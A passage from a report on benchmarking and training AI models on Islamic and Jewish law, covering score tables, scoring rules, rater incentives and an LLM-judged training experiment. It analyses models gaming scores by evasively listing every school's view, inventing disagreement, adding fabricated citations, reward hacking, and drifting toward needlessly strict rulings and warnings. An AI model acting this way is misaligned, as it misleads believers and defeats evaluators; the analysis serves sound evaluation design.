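| GPT-4o | 37 / 26 | 56 / 30 | 41 / 29 | 49 / 28 | 46 / 28 | 38 / 53 | 17 / 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 / 17 | 50 / 31 | 36 / 28 | 42 / 26 | 41 / 26 | 44 / 51 | 16 / 23 |
| Fanar | 35 / 23 | 35 / 31 | 42 / 28 | 35 / 29 | 37 / 28 | 38 / 48 | 26 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 / 7 | 28 / 6 | 24 / 2 | 24 / 8 | 24 / 6 | 39 / 36 | 38 / 58 |
| Allam | 22 / 7 | 27 / 11 | 21 / 11 | 26 / 7 | 24 / 9 | 36 / 45 | 40 / 46 |
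| Aya Expanse 8B | 11 / 10 | 15 / 6 | 14 / 5 | 21 / 7 | 15 / 7 | 46 / 47 | 39 / 47 |

Every model did worse in Arabic, even though the encyclopedia is in Arabic. In English, GPT-4o did best on the Hanafi school and worst on the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because more Hanafi material is available online. GPT-4o also wrote the question-answer pairs and graded the answers, including its own, which may have contributed to its narrow lead.

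These scores show how well a model could do by surveying alone. If every survey got a 2, a model that surveyed on all 960 questions would average 2. That is higher than the average of any model with more wrong answers than fully correct ones, which here means Gemma, Allam and Aya in both languages. In Arabic, it is within a tenth of a point of GPT-4o, the best model, which averages about 2.09. These models are old, and surveying would help a stronger model on fewer questions because it would be sure of more rulings.

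Nobody has counted how many of the answers were surveys of the schools' views. The partly correct answers must include many with a missing condition or a wrong detail. Atif and colleagues noticed that models often added information beyond the question. They warn that relevant extra material could lower a correct answer from 3 to 2, and leave open whether it should. So listing the views can lower the score by a point when the model also gives the right ruling, and raise it by a point when the model would otherwise have guessed wrong. The judge was also unlikely to spot an evasion, because its instructions included the two answers but not the question.

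GPT-4o gave about 254 partly correct answers in Arabic. A scholar who spent two minutes on each would need about eight and a half hours to separate the answers that list every school's view from those with other errors.

### IslamicMMLU

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Of the 4,000 questions on fiqh, 3,200 have a right answer. One of these asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The right answer is that it is a communal obligation, meaning it is enough for some people to fulfil it. The wrong options include the Maliki position, that it is recommended, and the Hanbali one, that it is an obligation on each individual, so a model has to match the ruling to the school.

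The questions come from a comparative work on the four schools by Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. Language models extracted the rulings and wrote the questions, and a professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo approved 207 of a sample of 213. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on fiqh, with 89.1 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 87.9 and GPT-5.2 with 85.9. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.7 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 45.2. When a question named a school, a common error was to give another school's ruling.

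GPT-4o scored 78.5 per cent on these multiple-choice questions, but only 28 per cent of its Arabic answers in FiqhQA were fully correct. The two sets of questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the format probably explains part of the gap. Abdelaal and colleagues point out that guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. Multiple choice also has no category for partly correct answers, which made up about half of GPT-4o's Arabic results in FiqhQA. GPT-4o's advantage on Hanafi questions also disappears. It scored 75.9 per cent on them, its lowest result for any of the four schools, and 83.7 per cent on Hanbali ones.

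The remaining 800 questions test which school a model favours when the question names none. Each of the four options is one school's unlabelled ruling, so a model with no preference should choose each about 25 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6 per cent of the time, and the models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32 to 33 per cent of the time.

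Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Claude's chi-squared statistic, which measures imbalance, is 16.06. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions and chose the Hanbali option 35.6 per cent of the time, its statistic must be at least 48, which is far stronger evidence of a preference.

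The answer options can also make a model appear to prefer one school. In the published example, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option calls the marriage valid, and the other three call it invalid in slightly different words. A model that picked "valid" or "invalid" at random would choose the Hanafi option half the time. Counting how often a model chooses each ruling, as well as each school, would reveal this.

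Neither part of the test can show whether a model lists every school's view, because the instructions allow only a single letter as the answer. The format prevents an evasive list when the question names a school, but when the question names none, it also prevents the best reply, which is to set out the schools' views or ask which school the woman follows. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, combines multiple choice with questions about a supplied passage and questions with no supporting material. A model could list every view in answer to the last kind, but someone would have to count those lists separately from the errors.

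A developer could ask for the same ruling as a multiple-choice question and as an open question. If a model reliably picks the Maliki ruling from four options but writes "scholars differ" when asked openly, it has some knowledge that it isn't using. A model that fails in both formats probably lists every school's view because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

### Saying "I don't know" instead

Muslim jurists had a rule against evading a question by listing opinions as early as the thirteenth century. Al-Nawawi wrote a chapter then on how a mufti should behave, published in translation as *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* (2019). He writes that a mufti should not reply only that "there is a difference of opinion" or that there are "two positions", because these are not answers. The questioner wants something to act on, so the mufti should give the preferred opinion. If he doesn't know it, he should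 wait until it becomes clear to him or decline to answer.

Al-Nawawi also recommended brevity. He tells of a judge who received a question ending in "Is it permissible or not?" and wrote back, "No, and with Allah is every success." He also reports that Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, answered "I don't know" to 32 of 48 questions. Fatwa authorities still follow the same principle. Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, for example, forbids a mufti to answer a question about a matter he knows nothing about.

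When a model declines to answer, users know they need to ask someone else. A vague survey leaves them equally uninformed, but they may mistake it for a scholar's considered view.

Atif and colleagues used a tenth of their questions, 48 in each language, to test whether models would decline to answer when unsure. They told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail if they didn't. A stricter version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for a mistake. Both versions forbade unnecessary information and proofs from scripture, and allowed the models to mention disagreement only within the named school. The models therefore had to either give that school's ruling or decline to answer.

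The language of the question made a large difference. Gemini's 90 per cent abstention rate was for Arabic questions with the milder instructions. In English it declined 20 per cent and got about 40 per cent wrong. GPT-4o declined no English questions and got about 45 per cent wrong. The stricter instructions led GPT-4o to decline 38 per cent of the Arabic questions, but 30 per cent of its answers were still wrong. Under the stricter instructions, Fanar declined 84 per cent of questions in Arabic but 4 per cent in English, down from 25 per cent in English under the milder ones. With 48 questions, each answer changes a rate by about two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are too large to dismiss.

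Instructions alone therefore don't reliably get a model to admit ignorance. These instructions also ruled out listing every school's view, so we can't tell from them what a model would do if it were free to do so. The main FiqhQA test may have allowed it, but Atif and colleagues did not publish the instructions for that test.

### When listing views is right

Listing every school's view is often the best answer to a question that names no school. In IslamOnline's *Should a mufti tell all different views*, Sano Koutoub Moustapha, a professor of fiqh at the International Islamic University in Malaysia, strongly recommends that muftis tell the questioner all the opinions. He holds that people may follow any opinion established by qualified scholars. The mufti can then advise the questioner on which one suits their circumstances, and may even insist on one.

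Sano and al-Nawawi seem to disagree because they have different questioners in mind. Al-Nawawi was mainly advising muftis who answer from within a school, while Sano describes someone who is free to choose among schools. A person who says "I follow the Maliki school" has already chosen. Sano also expects the mufti to help the questioner decide, so even he would not accept a bare list.

An answer can report that jurists disagree and still tell readers which side their school takes. Malaysia's Federal Territories Mufti Office did this when someone asked whether pilgrims performing umrah, the lesser pilgrimage to Mecca, must walk around the Kaaba a final time before they leave. The office explained that jurists differ, then quoted al-Nawawi's statement that the soundest opinion in the Shafi'i school makes it obligatory.

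The same arguments apply to halakha. If someone asks whether rice is permitted at Passover and doesn't mention a community, the answer has to give both the Sephardi and Ashkenazi rulings. In an opinion piece for J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, Danielle Sobkin complains that AI reduces centuries of Jewish debate to a single answer. She adds that the digitised sources lean heavily towards Ashkenazi authorities, so a model that gives one ruling by default may well give the Ashkenazi one.

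Sobkin asked a chatbot called Rebbe.io whether she could walk through a hallway with motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath if it was her only way out. The chatbot gave three legal grounds for permitting it and advised her to consult her local Orthodox rabbi. All three grounds lead to the same ruling, so this isn't a survey answer, but a rater who counted opinions without reading them could easily mistake it for one.

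The ordinary questions that Akbar and colleagues put to chatbots also called for a survey of opinions. None of them named a school, and one explicitly asked for the different opinions on music. On a five-point scale for handling uncertainty, which included acknowledging legitimate disagreement, Gemini scored highest at 3.8, followed by Claude at 3.7. Those scores were fair for such questions. But many of the answers blended opinions, and a Maliki could not have used them even to look up his own school's view.

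Listing several views is also right when the school itself is divided, but the answer should still say which one the school has settled on, if any. An answer about the Hanbali view of funeral prayer in absentia could mention Ahmad ibn Hanbal's reported objection, as long as it gives the majority view as the ruling.

### A scoring rule

A rater can tell these cases from evasion by looking for the sentence that answers the question. If the question names a school, the rater compares the sentence giving that school's ruling with the reference answer and gives no credit for other schools' views. The table applies this rule to the question about the uncle.

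| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "No", with or without the other schools' views | 3 |
| A labelled list that gives the Maliki ruling correctly | 3 |
| "I don't know the Maliki ruling" | 2 |
| "Scholars differ", with no ruling for the Maliki school | 1 |
| A labelled list that gives the Maliki ruling wrongly | 1 |
| "Yes" | 1 |

At 40 per cent confidence in the ruling, a model's expected score is now 1.8 for a direct answer, 1.8 for a labelled list, 1 for a vague survey and 2 for admitting that it doesn't know. Listing every school's view no longer protects the score from a wrong ruling, because only the Maliki entry counts. A model that gives the right ruling can still mention the other schools without losing a point. The rater should take off marks for mistakes about those schools, or models could add careless claims to the list.

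The score for "I don't know" sets how confident a model must be before it answers. At 2, answering gives a better expected score when the model is more than 50 per cent confident, and at 1.5, when it is more than 25 per cent confident. A high value could produce a model that hardly ever answers, like Gemini in Arabic. A developer might start low and raise the value as the model learns more rulings.

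When the question names no school, or asks for a comparison, the rater scores each school's entry separately and averages the scores. If the schools differ, a reply that asks which school the user follows should get full marks, but one that presents a single ruling as the view of all Muslims should not. If all the schools agree, it is false to say that "scholars differ." The rater needs to see the whole conversation because the user may have named a school several messages earlier.

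A model could still hedge under this rule by claiming that Malikis disagree among themselves. Raters can catch this only if the reference answer records whether the school is divided on the point and, if so, which opinion the school relies on. They would then mark an invented disagreement as an error without penalizing a real one.

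## Do raters favour strict rulings, and do models then grow stricter?

When a model is uncertain about a ruling, it can also give the strictest plausible one as a precaution. If raters forgive a needless prohibition more easily than a mistaken permission, training on their ratings could push the model towards stricter rulings than the school holds. This shift, called stringency drift, has been predicted but not observed. The prediction follows from a simple calculation about incentives, and Muslim and Jewish legal texts contain reasons both for and against rating this way. The closest measurements found errors towards leniency, but in models built for the general public and not trained on jurists' ratings.

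### Strict, cautious or silent

Suppose an Ashkenazi family asks whether it may keep lentils in the cupboard over Passover, which Isserles allows.

| Reply | Type of reply |
|---|---|
| "Yes, as long as you don't eat them." | Correct ruling |
| "Yes, but you could put them out of reach so that nobody eats them by mistake." | Correct ruling with cautious advice |
| "I don't know. Ask your rabbi." | Abstention |
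| "No, you must remove them." | Wrongly strict ruling |

Only the last reply misstates the law. A model that declines most questions, as Gemini did when Atif and colleagues tested it in Arabic, is cautious without being strict. A prohibition is correct when the school does prohibit something, so "no" would be right if the family asked about eating the lentils.

Cautious advice becomes an error when the model presents it as law. In fiqh, "disliked" is a legal category between "permitted" and "forbidden", so a model that calls a permitted act disliked has changed the ruling. Advice such as "you may prefer to avoid it" leaves the ruling unchanged.

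### When forbidding pays

Suppose a rater gives 10 to a correct ruling, 8 to a wrongly strict one and 2 to a wrongly permissive one. A wrong permission then costs 8 points and a wrong prohibition costs 2, so the rater minds the permissive error four times as much. If p is the chance that the school forbids the act, the expected ratings are

"permitted": 10 − 8p

"forbidden": 10 − 2(1 − p) = 8 + 2p.

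| Chance that the school forbids it | Expected rating for "permitted" | Expected rating for "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 9.0 |

When the probability p that an act is forbidden is above 20 per cent, the model scores best by forbidding it. At 25 per cent, it forbids the act even though that ruling is wrong three times in four. More generally, if raters penalise a wrong permission k times as heavily as a wrong prohibition, forbidding scores better whenever p is above 1/(1 + k).

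The effect on a whole subject can be large. Suppose a model is asked about a hundred modern contracts, of which the school permits 75 and forbids 25, and it can't tell which are which. If it permits everything, it gets 75 right and averages 8.0. If it forbids everything, it gets 25 right and averages 8.5. After a switch from the first approach to the second, the developer would see ratings rise by half a point, though accuracy had fallen from 75 to 25 per cent. The raters in this example already know every ruling and spot every wrong answer, so more careful rating would not help. Penalising wrongly strict and wrongly lenient answers equally would help, and so would teaching the model the rulings, since a model that knows the answer gains nothing by being too strict.

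With these marks, "I don't know" can earn a higher expected rating than both rulings only if raters give it more than 8.4, because the better of the two rulings always has an expected rating of at least 8.4.

A model could start adding more warnings before it starts forbidding more acts. Suppose raters give "permitted, but better avoided" 9.5 when the school permits the act and 6 when it forbids it, because the warning makes the mistake less serious. That reply has the highest expected rating when p, the chance that the school forbids the act, is between about 11 and 27 per cent. The model would attach warnings to many acts that the school permits without reservation. A rater who checked only whether each act was permitted would find most of these answers correct and might miss the change.

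Some scoring instructions already penalise the two kinds of error unequally. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a test of Arabic financial reasoning that includes 2,000 questions based on published fatwas. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. Its rubric includes a critical check for answers that normalise something prohibited, while requirements the model invented count against accuracy. SAHM uses these scores to test models, but if a developer used a similar rubric for training, the size of the two deductions would determine how strongly the rubric favoured prohibition.

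### More rounds of training

A small preference can compound if a developer trains a model, collects new ratings on its answers and trains it again. Suppose raters prefer the stricter of two answers in 60 per cent of comparisons when they can't settle the question from memory. By the usual formula for reward models, a round of training at strength 1 multiplies the odds of a strict answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The middle column of the table starts from a model that gives the strict answer 20 per cent of the time.

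| After round | Strict answers, if raters' preference stays at 60% | Strict answers, if it rises by 5 points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 46% | 62% |
| 4 | 56% | 83% |

The last column represents raters who learn from the model. A young scholar who joins the project in the third round may have read hundreds of the model's answers. A ruling that the original raters found severe may seem normal to this scholar, who then marks down a lenient answer they would have accepted. The increase of five points a round is an assumption, and the same arithmetic would make a model more lenient if raters preferred lenient answers.

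How strict the model becomes depends heavily on the project's design. If the developer goes back to the original model before each round and the raters' preference stays at 60 per cent, the share of strict answers stays at 27 per cent. If the preference rises instead, the share still reaches only 43 per cent in round four. Checking answers against the school's books removes the effect of the raters' changing sense of what is normal, because the text of al-Nawawi's *Minhaj* is the same in every round.

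### Precaution and ease in Islamic law

Islamic law gives jurists a respectable reason to penalise permissive errors more heavily than strict ones, though whether they would do so is an empirical question. The reason is precaution, which Muslim jurists call *ihtiyat*. A hadith included by both al-Bukhari and Muslim, and quoted in Abu Amina Elias' *Hadith on Law* (2011), says that the lawful and the unlawful are clear but that doubtful matters lie between them. It says that whoever avoids these matters protects his religion and his honour, while whoever enters them is like a shepherd at the edge of a sanctuary, grazing his flock, which will soon stray inside.

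The shepherd also illustrates the reasoning behind *sadd al-dhari'a*, or blocking the means, the practice of forbidding an otherwise lawful act because it is likely to lead to an unlawful one. Indonesia's council of Muslim scholars, the MUI, applied it to yoga in 2009. The council forbade yoga with Hindu rituals, used blocking the means to forbid yoga with meditation and mantras, and permitted purely physical exercise.

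Other texts warn against needless strictness. The Qur'an (16:116) condemns people who falsely declare things lawful or unlawful, so it treats both errors as serious. Malaysia's Federal Territories Mufti Office quotes a hadith that religion is easy and will defeat anyone who makes it too hard. The office also cites the fifteenth-century scholar Ibn Hajar, who explained that the hadith restrains excess that exhausts people or makes them neglect their obligations, but does not discourage them from striving for excellence in worship.

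The eighth-century jurist Sufyan al-Thawri said that real knowledge lies in granting a concession on a reliable basis, whereas "anybody" can give the strictest opinion well (translated by Abu Amina Elias in *Sufyan on Fatwa*, 2019). A strict answer therefore gives raters poor evidence of learning. A lenient answer from a language model is no better evidence, because a model can grant a concession without any basis.

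The hadith on doubtful matters describes them as things "about which many people do not know". It guides the conduct of a person in doubt but doesn't make the doubtful act forbidden. A model's ignorance of the Maliki ruling on a contract also doesn't make that ruling doubtful for Malikis. The honest reply is "I don't know", perhaps with a suggestion to wait until a scholar has answered.

A school's jurists have also already included in their rulings whatever precaution they thought necessary. The MUI, for example, considered the danger of mantras and still permitted the exercises, so a rater who rewards a total ban as the safer answer is applying the same precaution a second time.

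### The power of leniency in halakha

Jewish law has an explicit rule for cases of doubt in which one sage forbids something and another permits it. Posen Library's *Tosefta on Biblical and Rabbinic Law* translates an early collection of rabbinic teachings in which Rabbi Joshua ben Korha says to follow the stricter view in matters of Torah law and the more lenient view in matters of rabbinic law. The Talmud repeats the discussion, and in Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Zayin, Part 2*, Rabbi Joseph declares that the law follows this opinion.

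In the calculation, k would be above 1 for Torah law and below 1 for rabbinic law. If raters minded a wrong prohibition twice as much as a wrong permission in rabbinic law, a model would score best by forbidding only when p was above two thirds. So even raters who applied the rule when marking would not push a model towards strictness on every subject. But the rule is for people faced with two authorities who disagree, so it doesn't apply to a model that can't recall what Isserles wrote.

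The Talmud's best-known phrase in favour of leniency, *koach de-hetera adif* ("the strength of leniency is preferable"), has a narrower meaning in its original setting than its later fame suggests. In tractate Beitzah 2b (translated on Sefaria), the rabbis ask why the Mishnah, the law code on which the Talmud comments, records a dispute about an egg laid on a festival rather than about the hen. One suggestion is that the egg shows how far the lenient side was prepared to go. The passage uses the phrase to explain how the dispute is presented, not to decide who is right.

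Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained the preference in almost the same way as Sufyan. Torah In Motion's *Beitza 2* translates him as saying that the lenient authority relies on his learning and isn't afraid to permit, whereas "anyone can be strict even in that which is permissible".

The same page of the Talmud has an example of deliberate strictness. The editor of the Mishnah adopted a lenient opinion about using certain objects on the Sabbath but a strict one for festivals. The Talmud explains that people already took the Sabbath seriously, but might treat festivals with contempt because the festival rules were looser. A rater should reward a model for reporting the strict festival rule, but not for extending it to the Sabbath.

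The Jerusalem Talmud, the less authoritative of the two Talmuds, contains the sharpest criticism of needless prohibition. *The Talmud Yerushalmi's attitude towards stringency (Chumra) and Prohibiting the Permissible* (2021) collects the passages. In one, Nathan bar Ba says he can tell the roe of permitted fish from that of forbidden fish, but when Samuel tests him with roe from a permitted fish, he calls it forbidden. Samuel replies that this mistake doesn't trouble him, but that Nathan will end up permitting something forbidden. On a plain reading, Samuel penalises the strict error lightly, like the rater in the calculation, but still takes it as proof that the expert can't be trusted. A developer should likewise distrust a model that makes strict errors, since a model that wrongly forbids keeping lentils in the cupboard doesn't know the law of legumes.

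Rabbi Eliezer taught that it is as forbidden to declare the pure impure as to declare the impure pure, and later authorities extended this from purity to what is permitted in general. One medieval responsum reports that Jews in France ate a certain kind of butter and, citing this teaching, criticised the Ashkenazim who refused it. Maimonides went further, writing that anyone who prohibits oil made by non-Jews commits a great sin, because he rebels against the early rabbinical court that permitted it.

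These texts allow private strictness. The Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals' *On How to Lean toward Leniency* notes general agreement that a halakhic authority may add stringencies to his own practice, but treats how far he may impose them on others as a serious question. A rabbi who avoids a permitted food at home should therefore give full marks to an answer that permits it.

### How a community became stricter

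Orthodox Jews went through a comparable change in the twentieth century. In his 1994 essay *Rupture and Reconstruction*, Haym Soloveitchik argues that they used to learn much of their practice by watching their parents and neighbours, and that books later replaced the home as the main authority.

His clearest example is matzah. At the Passover meal, each person must eat a piece at least the size of an olive, and for centuries people ate about as much as their parents had. In the eighteenth century, two leading Talmudists noticed that the customary amount didn't fit other measurements in Jewish law and argued that it should be roughly doubled, but practice didn't change. Around 1940, Rabbi Yeshayahu Karelitz published an essay in which he again insisted on about twice the usual amount. Within a decade people began to adopt the larger amount, and by the 1990s it was almost obligatory among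 younger religious Jews.

The stricter argument had been in print for two centuries, so its availability can't explain the change. Soloveitchik argues that family practice had lost the authority to overrule it. A language model also has no upbringing in family practice. It learns from texts, and on many points it has no information about ordinary practice to weigh against a strict passage.

Soloveitchik also describes a habit he calls "maximum position compliance". Someone who learns from books finds many opinions on each question, and tries to satisfy as many as possible at once. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If five authorities each forbid a different fifth of all practices, independently of one another, a person who wants to satisfy all five must avoid

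1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of them. Real authorities agree more often than that, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be well above 20 per cent. A model could reach the same result by listing every school's view and then advising the user to follow the strictest. Each view in the list might be accurate, and the advice would match no school.

Learning from texts doesn't always lead to strictness. Soloveitchik points out that the traditional kosher kitchen, with its separate sinks, cupboards and towels for milk and meat, goes far beyond what the written law requires. A model that knew only the codes would be more lenient here than most observant households. He also mentions other causes of stringency, including religious one-upmanship and a group's wish to set itself apart. According to the Jewish Press (2022), readers embraced the essay as a single explanation for many changes, but Soloveitchik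 considered parts of that reading a serious misunderstanding. The essay supports the idea that stringency can build up when people lose a fixed point of comparison, but it contains no measurements of raters or models.

### Fourteen fatwas on yoga

The most direct evidence on the direction of errors contradicts the prediction. For *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Jan (2026) collected fourteen fatwas on yoga from scholars and institutions in countries including Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Zambia and the United States. In June 2025 he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, what each fatwa had ruled, using plain questions such as "What's MUI's fatwā on yoga?". He counted an answer as accurate if its conclusion matched the fatwa, even if its reasoning was poor.

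ChatGPT was right in six cases and wrong in eight, and all eight errors made the ruling more permissive.

| What ChatGPT did | Fatwas |
|---|---|
| Found no ruling and inferred that the source would permit yoga | Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid; Jamia Binoria Aalamia, Pakistan; Jamiatul Ulama South Africa |
| Cited the right source but, by Jan's scoring, reversed its conclusion | Assim al-Hakeem; Malaysian National Fatwa Council; IslamWeb |
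| Relied on an unrelated fatwa about fire cupping | Darul Iftaa Mahmudiyyah, Zambia |
| Relied on a news article, a Reddit thread and Wikipedia | Dar al-Ifta, Egypt |

Al-Munajjid's fatwa forbids all yoga, and its page on Islam Q&A had more than 345,000 views. ChatGPT linked to the video in which Assim al-Hakeem forbids yoga, but said that he allowed it and quoted a different scholar named al-Hakeem as support.

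Three of the eight errors are doubtful. According to Jan's own summaries, Dar al-Ifta did not object to the physical movements but rejected the name "yoga". IslamWeb said a version without the religious elements might be permissible, though it didn't recommend it. The Malaysian council objected to yoga that includes those elements. Yet Jan scored all three as bans. If ChatGPT's "physical yoga is allowed" counts as right in these cases, its score rises to nine out of fourteen.

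The errors still run in the same direction after this correction. Seven of the fatwas now count as permitting yoga on conditions and seven as rejecting it altogether, and all five remaining errors are on the seven that reject it. If the errors had fallen at random, this would happen about 1 per cent of the time, or 1.5 per cent with Jan's original scoring.

These percentages treat the fourteen answers as independent, but they probably weren't. A model that always replied "the exercise is fine, the worship is not" would be right about every conditional fatwa and wrong about every ban. ChatGPT departed from that reply only for Zakir Naik and South Africa's Muslim Judicial Council, whose bans it reported correctly. The study may therefore have repeatedly measured one popular opinion about yoga. It also tested whether ChatGPT could report a named body's fatwa, which is a different task from stating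 a school's ruling, and it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Counsel for believers

A larger and more recent test also found leniency. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions. Two LLM judges scored the advice from −1 (contrary to the user's own tradition) to +1 (advice a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). After the first reply, the user pushed back and asked for a more welcome answer.

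When the models didn't know the user's faith, they tended to present rulings as optional and guilt as something to get rid of. The two traditions with the most binding rules, one of them Sunni Islam, scored below zero on average. Adding one line saying that the user was a practising Muslim raised the Sunni score by half a point. The models' first answers became faithful to the tradition, but the models often gave way under pressure.

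The test measures faithful counsel rather than strictness. Its Sunni dilemmas come from al-Nawawi's collection of hadiths on good conduct, and its Jewish ones from an eighteenth-century book on character, so few of them depend on a condition in a legal manual. A bare prohibition doesn't earn full marks. In a Catholic case about assisted dying, the judges were told to give at most 0 to a reply that only stated the Church's ban and told the user to ask a priest. The pushback always favours the answer the user wants, so the test is good at catching models that give way, but it would reveal less about a model that invents extra duties for an anxious believer.

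Both studies tested products that companies had trained to please a broad public, and users generally like being told they may do what they asked about. Jurists who rate answers have different worries, so whether training makes a model more lenient or stricter may depend mainly on who does the rating. If a model starts out too permissive, raters who dislike permissive errors would at first make it more faithful to the school's actual position, and stringency drift would begin only once the model had passed that position. A developer who saw the early improvement could easily keep training too long.

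### Counting errors in both directions

To detect when a model starts growing stricter, a developer would need to measure two error rates before training and after each round: how often the model forbids what the school permits, and how often it permits what the school forbids. An overall accuracy score combines these errors, so it can't show the shift. Stringency drift would raise the first rate while the second fell or stayed the same, whereas both would rise if the model had only lost some knowledge of the law.

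About 200 questions on acts that the school permits would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false prohibitions from 10 to 20 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The test needs a similar number of questions on acts that the school forbids. Jan's sample had too few conditional rulings to show much about false prohibitions, since by his scoring ChatGPT could have been too strict on only four of the fourteen fatwas.

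Researchers could also sort the errors they have already collected by whether they are too lenient or too strict. In the IslamicMMLU question about the Shafi'i position on praying in congregation, for example, the Maliki option ("recommended") is too lenient and the Hanbali option (an individual duty) is too strict. This sorting could show which way each model leans before any jurist has trained it.

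Some questions have no strict side, and a count of strict rulings should exclude them. In a dispute over a debt, a ruling that is strict with the borrower is lenient with the lender. A rabbi who doubts the evidence that a missing husband has died is being strict about remarriage, but the wife bears the consequences and may have to stay single for the rest of her life.

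## What happened when models were trained on graded religious answers?

The predictions about citations, lists of views and strict rulings concern models trained on jurists' ratings. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on ratings from experts in one school and then checked its rulings against that school's books. The closest experiment is in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026), which trained three models on answers about Islam that a language model graded. Average accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

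### Five thousand questions and an LLM judge

The team started with the Arabic models ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B and with Qwen3-4B, a smaller multilingual model. Each went through two stages of training.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate 25,000 answers. Language models had used Qur'anic verses and hadiths to write both the questions and the answers.

The second stage used 5,000 questions in Arabic and English, each with a reference answer. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness, and the team trained the models on these scores. One published example, which tests knowledge of scripture rather than of a school's law, asks what will happen to a barrier mentioned in the Qur'an (18:98–99) when God's promise comes. The reference answer is that God will level it.

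Bhatia and colleagues tested the trained models on IslamicFaithQA, their own set of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. GPT-4.1 made the questions by rewriting items from earlier tests as open questions with one short answer. About 26 per cent concern inheritance and 17 per cent other jurisprudence. GPT-4.1 also marked the models' answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing them with the reference answers. On a sample of 200, its marks matched human marks 79 per cent of the time.

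The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Arabic, in English and on average. Each row adds something to the one above it.

| Stage | ALLaM-7B | Fanar-1-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.70 / 32.80 / 37.75 | 34.50 / 36.30 / 35.40 | 15.80 / 27.90 / 21.85 |
| Imitating written answers | 45.20 / 31.40 / 38.30 | 40.80 / 32.10 / 36.45 | 25.90 / 35.20 / 30.55 |
| Training on the judge's scores | 43.90 / 35.20 / 39.55 | 42.90 / 33.45 / 38.18 | 27.35 / 34.30 / 30.83 |
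| Retrieving Qur'anic verses | 46.42 / 35.10 / 40.76 | 47.90 / 34.50 / 41.20 | 35.20 / 42.50 / 38.85 |

Training on the scores added 1.25 points to ALLaM's average, 1.73 to Fanar's and 0.28 to Qwen's. ALLaM's Arabic score fell by 1.3 points, which is too small a drop to show reward hacking. Some variation between runs is normal, and the paper's tables give another model, Fanar-2-27B, two Arabic scores that are 2.2 points apart (48.2 and 50.4), although the team did not train it.

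The mix of languages could also explain ALLaM's result. The first stage, which the paper mostly describes as Arabic, raised ALLaM's Arabic score and lowered its English one. The second stage used both languages and partly reversed these changes. ALLaM finished above its original scores in both languages.

### Looking up verses

For the last row of the table, a search program found the five Qur'anic verses closest to each question and gave them to the model. This raised Qwen's average by 8.02 points, Fanar's by 3.02 and ALLaM's by 1.21. ALLaM's gain was about the same as its gain from training on the scores.

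Letting a model search for itself helped more. Bhatia and colleagues gave Qwen tools to search the Qur'an repeatedly and read individual verses, and its average score rose from 38.85 to 48.90. It used the tools about six times per question, and the average time per answer rose from 0.52 to 3.45 seconds. Qwen with simple retrieval had confused dawn with sunrise in a question about when the time for the dawn prayer begins, but with the tools it answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187.

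These gains came on top of the earlier training, so they don't show how much looking things up helps on its own. In Fanar-2-27B, which had no extra training, the average rose from 48.65 to 51.50 with simple retrieval and to 57.30 with the tools.

On this test, giving a model access to a text usually helped more than training it on a grader's scores. But the only text was the Qur'an, which rarely states the conditions that separate one school's ruling from another's. To get the same benefit for Maliki law, a developer would have to supply Maliki manuals.

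### Why the experiment doesn't settle the question

The grader was not a jurist, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was given the reference answer. According to a caption, the grader scored answers against the reference answer, but the printed instructions contain only the question and the model's answer. If the grader did not have the reference answer, fabricated citations could have misled it, as they misled the graders that Yin and colleagues tested.

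Bhatia and colleagues also did not publish the scores that the judge gave during training. If ALLaM's average score rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 while its accuracy rose by 1.25 points, most of the improvement was in something other than correctness, perhaps clarity or completeness. If the score rose only from 6 to 6.1, the training had little effect. The published results are compatible with both possibilities.

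Bhatia and colleagues also limited the test to questions with a single answer, because rulings that differ between schools of law are harder to mark reliably. A question about the funeral prayer for an absent person, for example, could appear only if it named a school. A model could therefore do well on IslamicFaithQA and still give Hanafi rulings to Malikis.

Surface markers would not necessarily show up in the scores either. The reference answers are short, and the marking instructions allow a longer answer if it includes the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. A model could add honorifics, a list of famous books and a fabricated citation without losing a mark.

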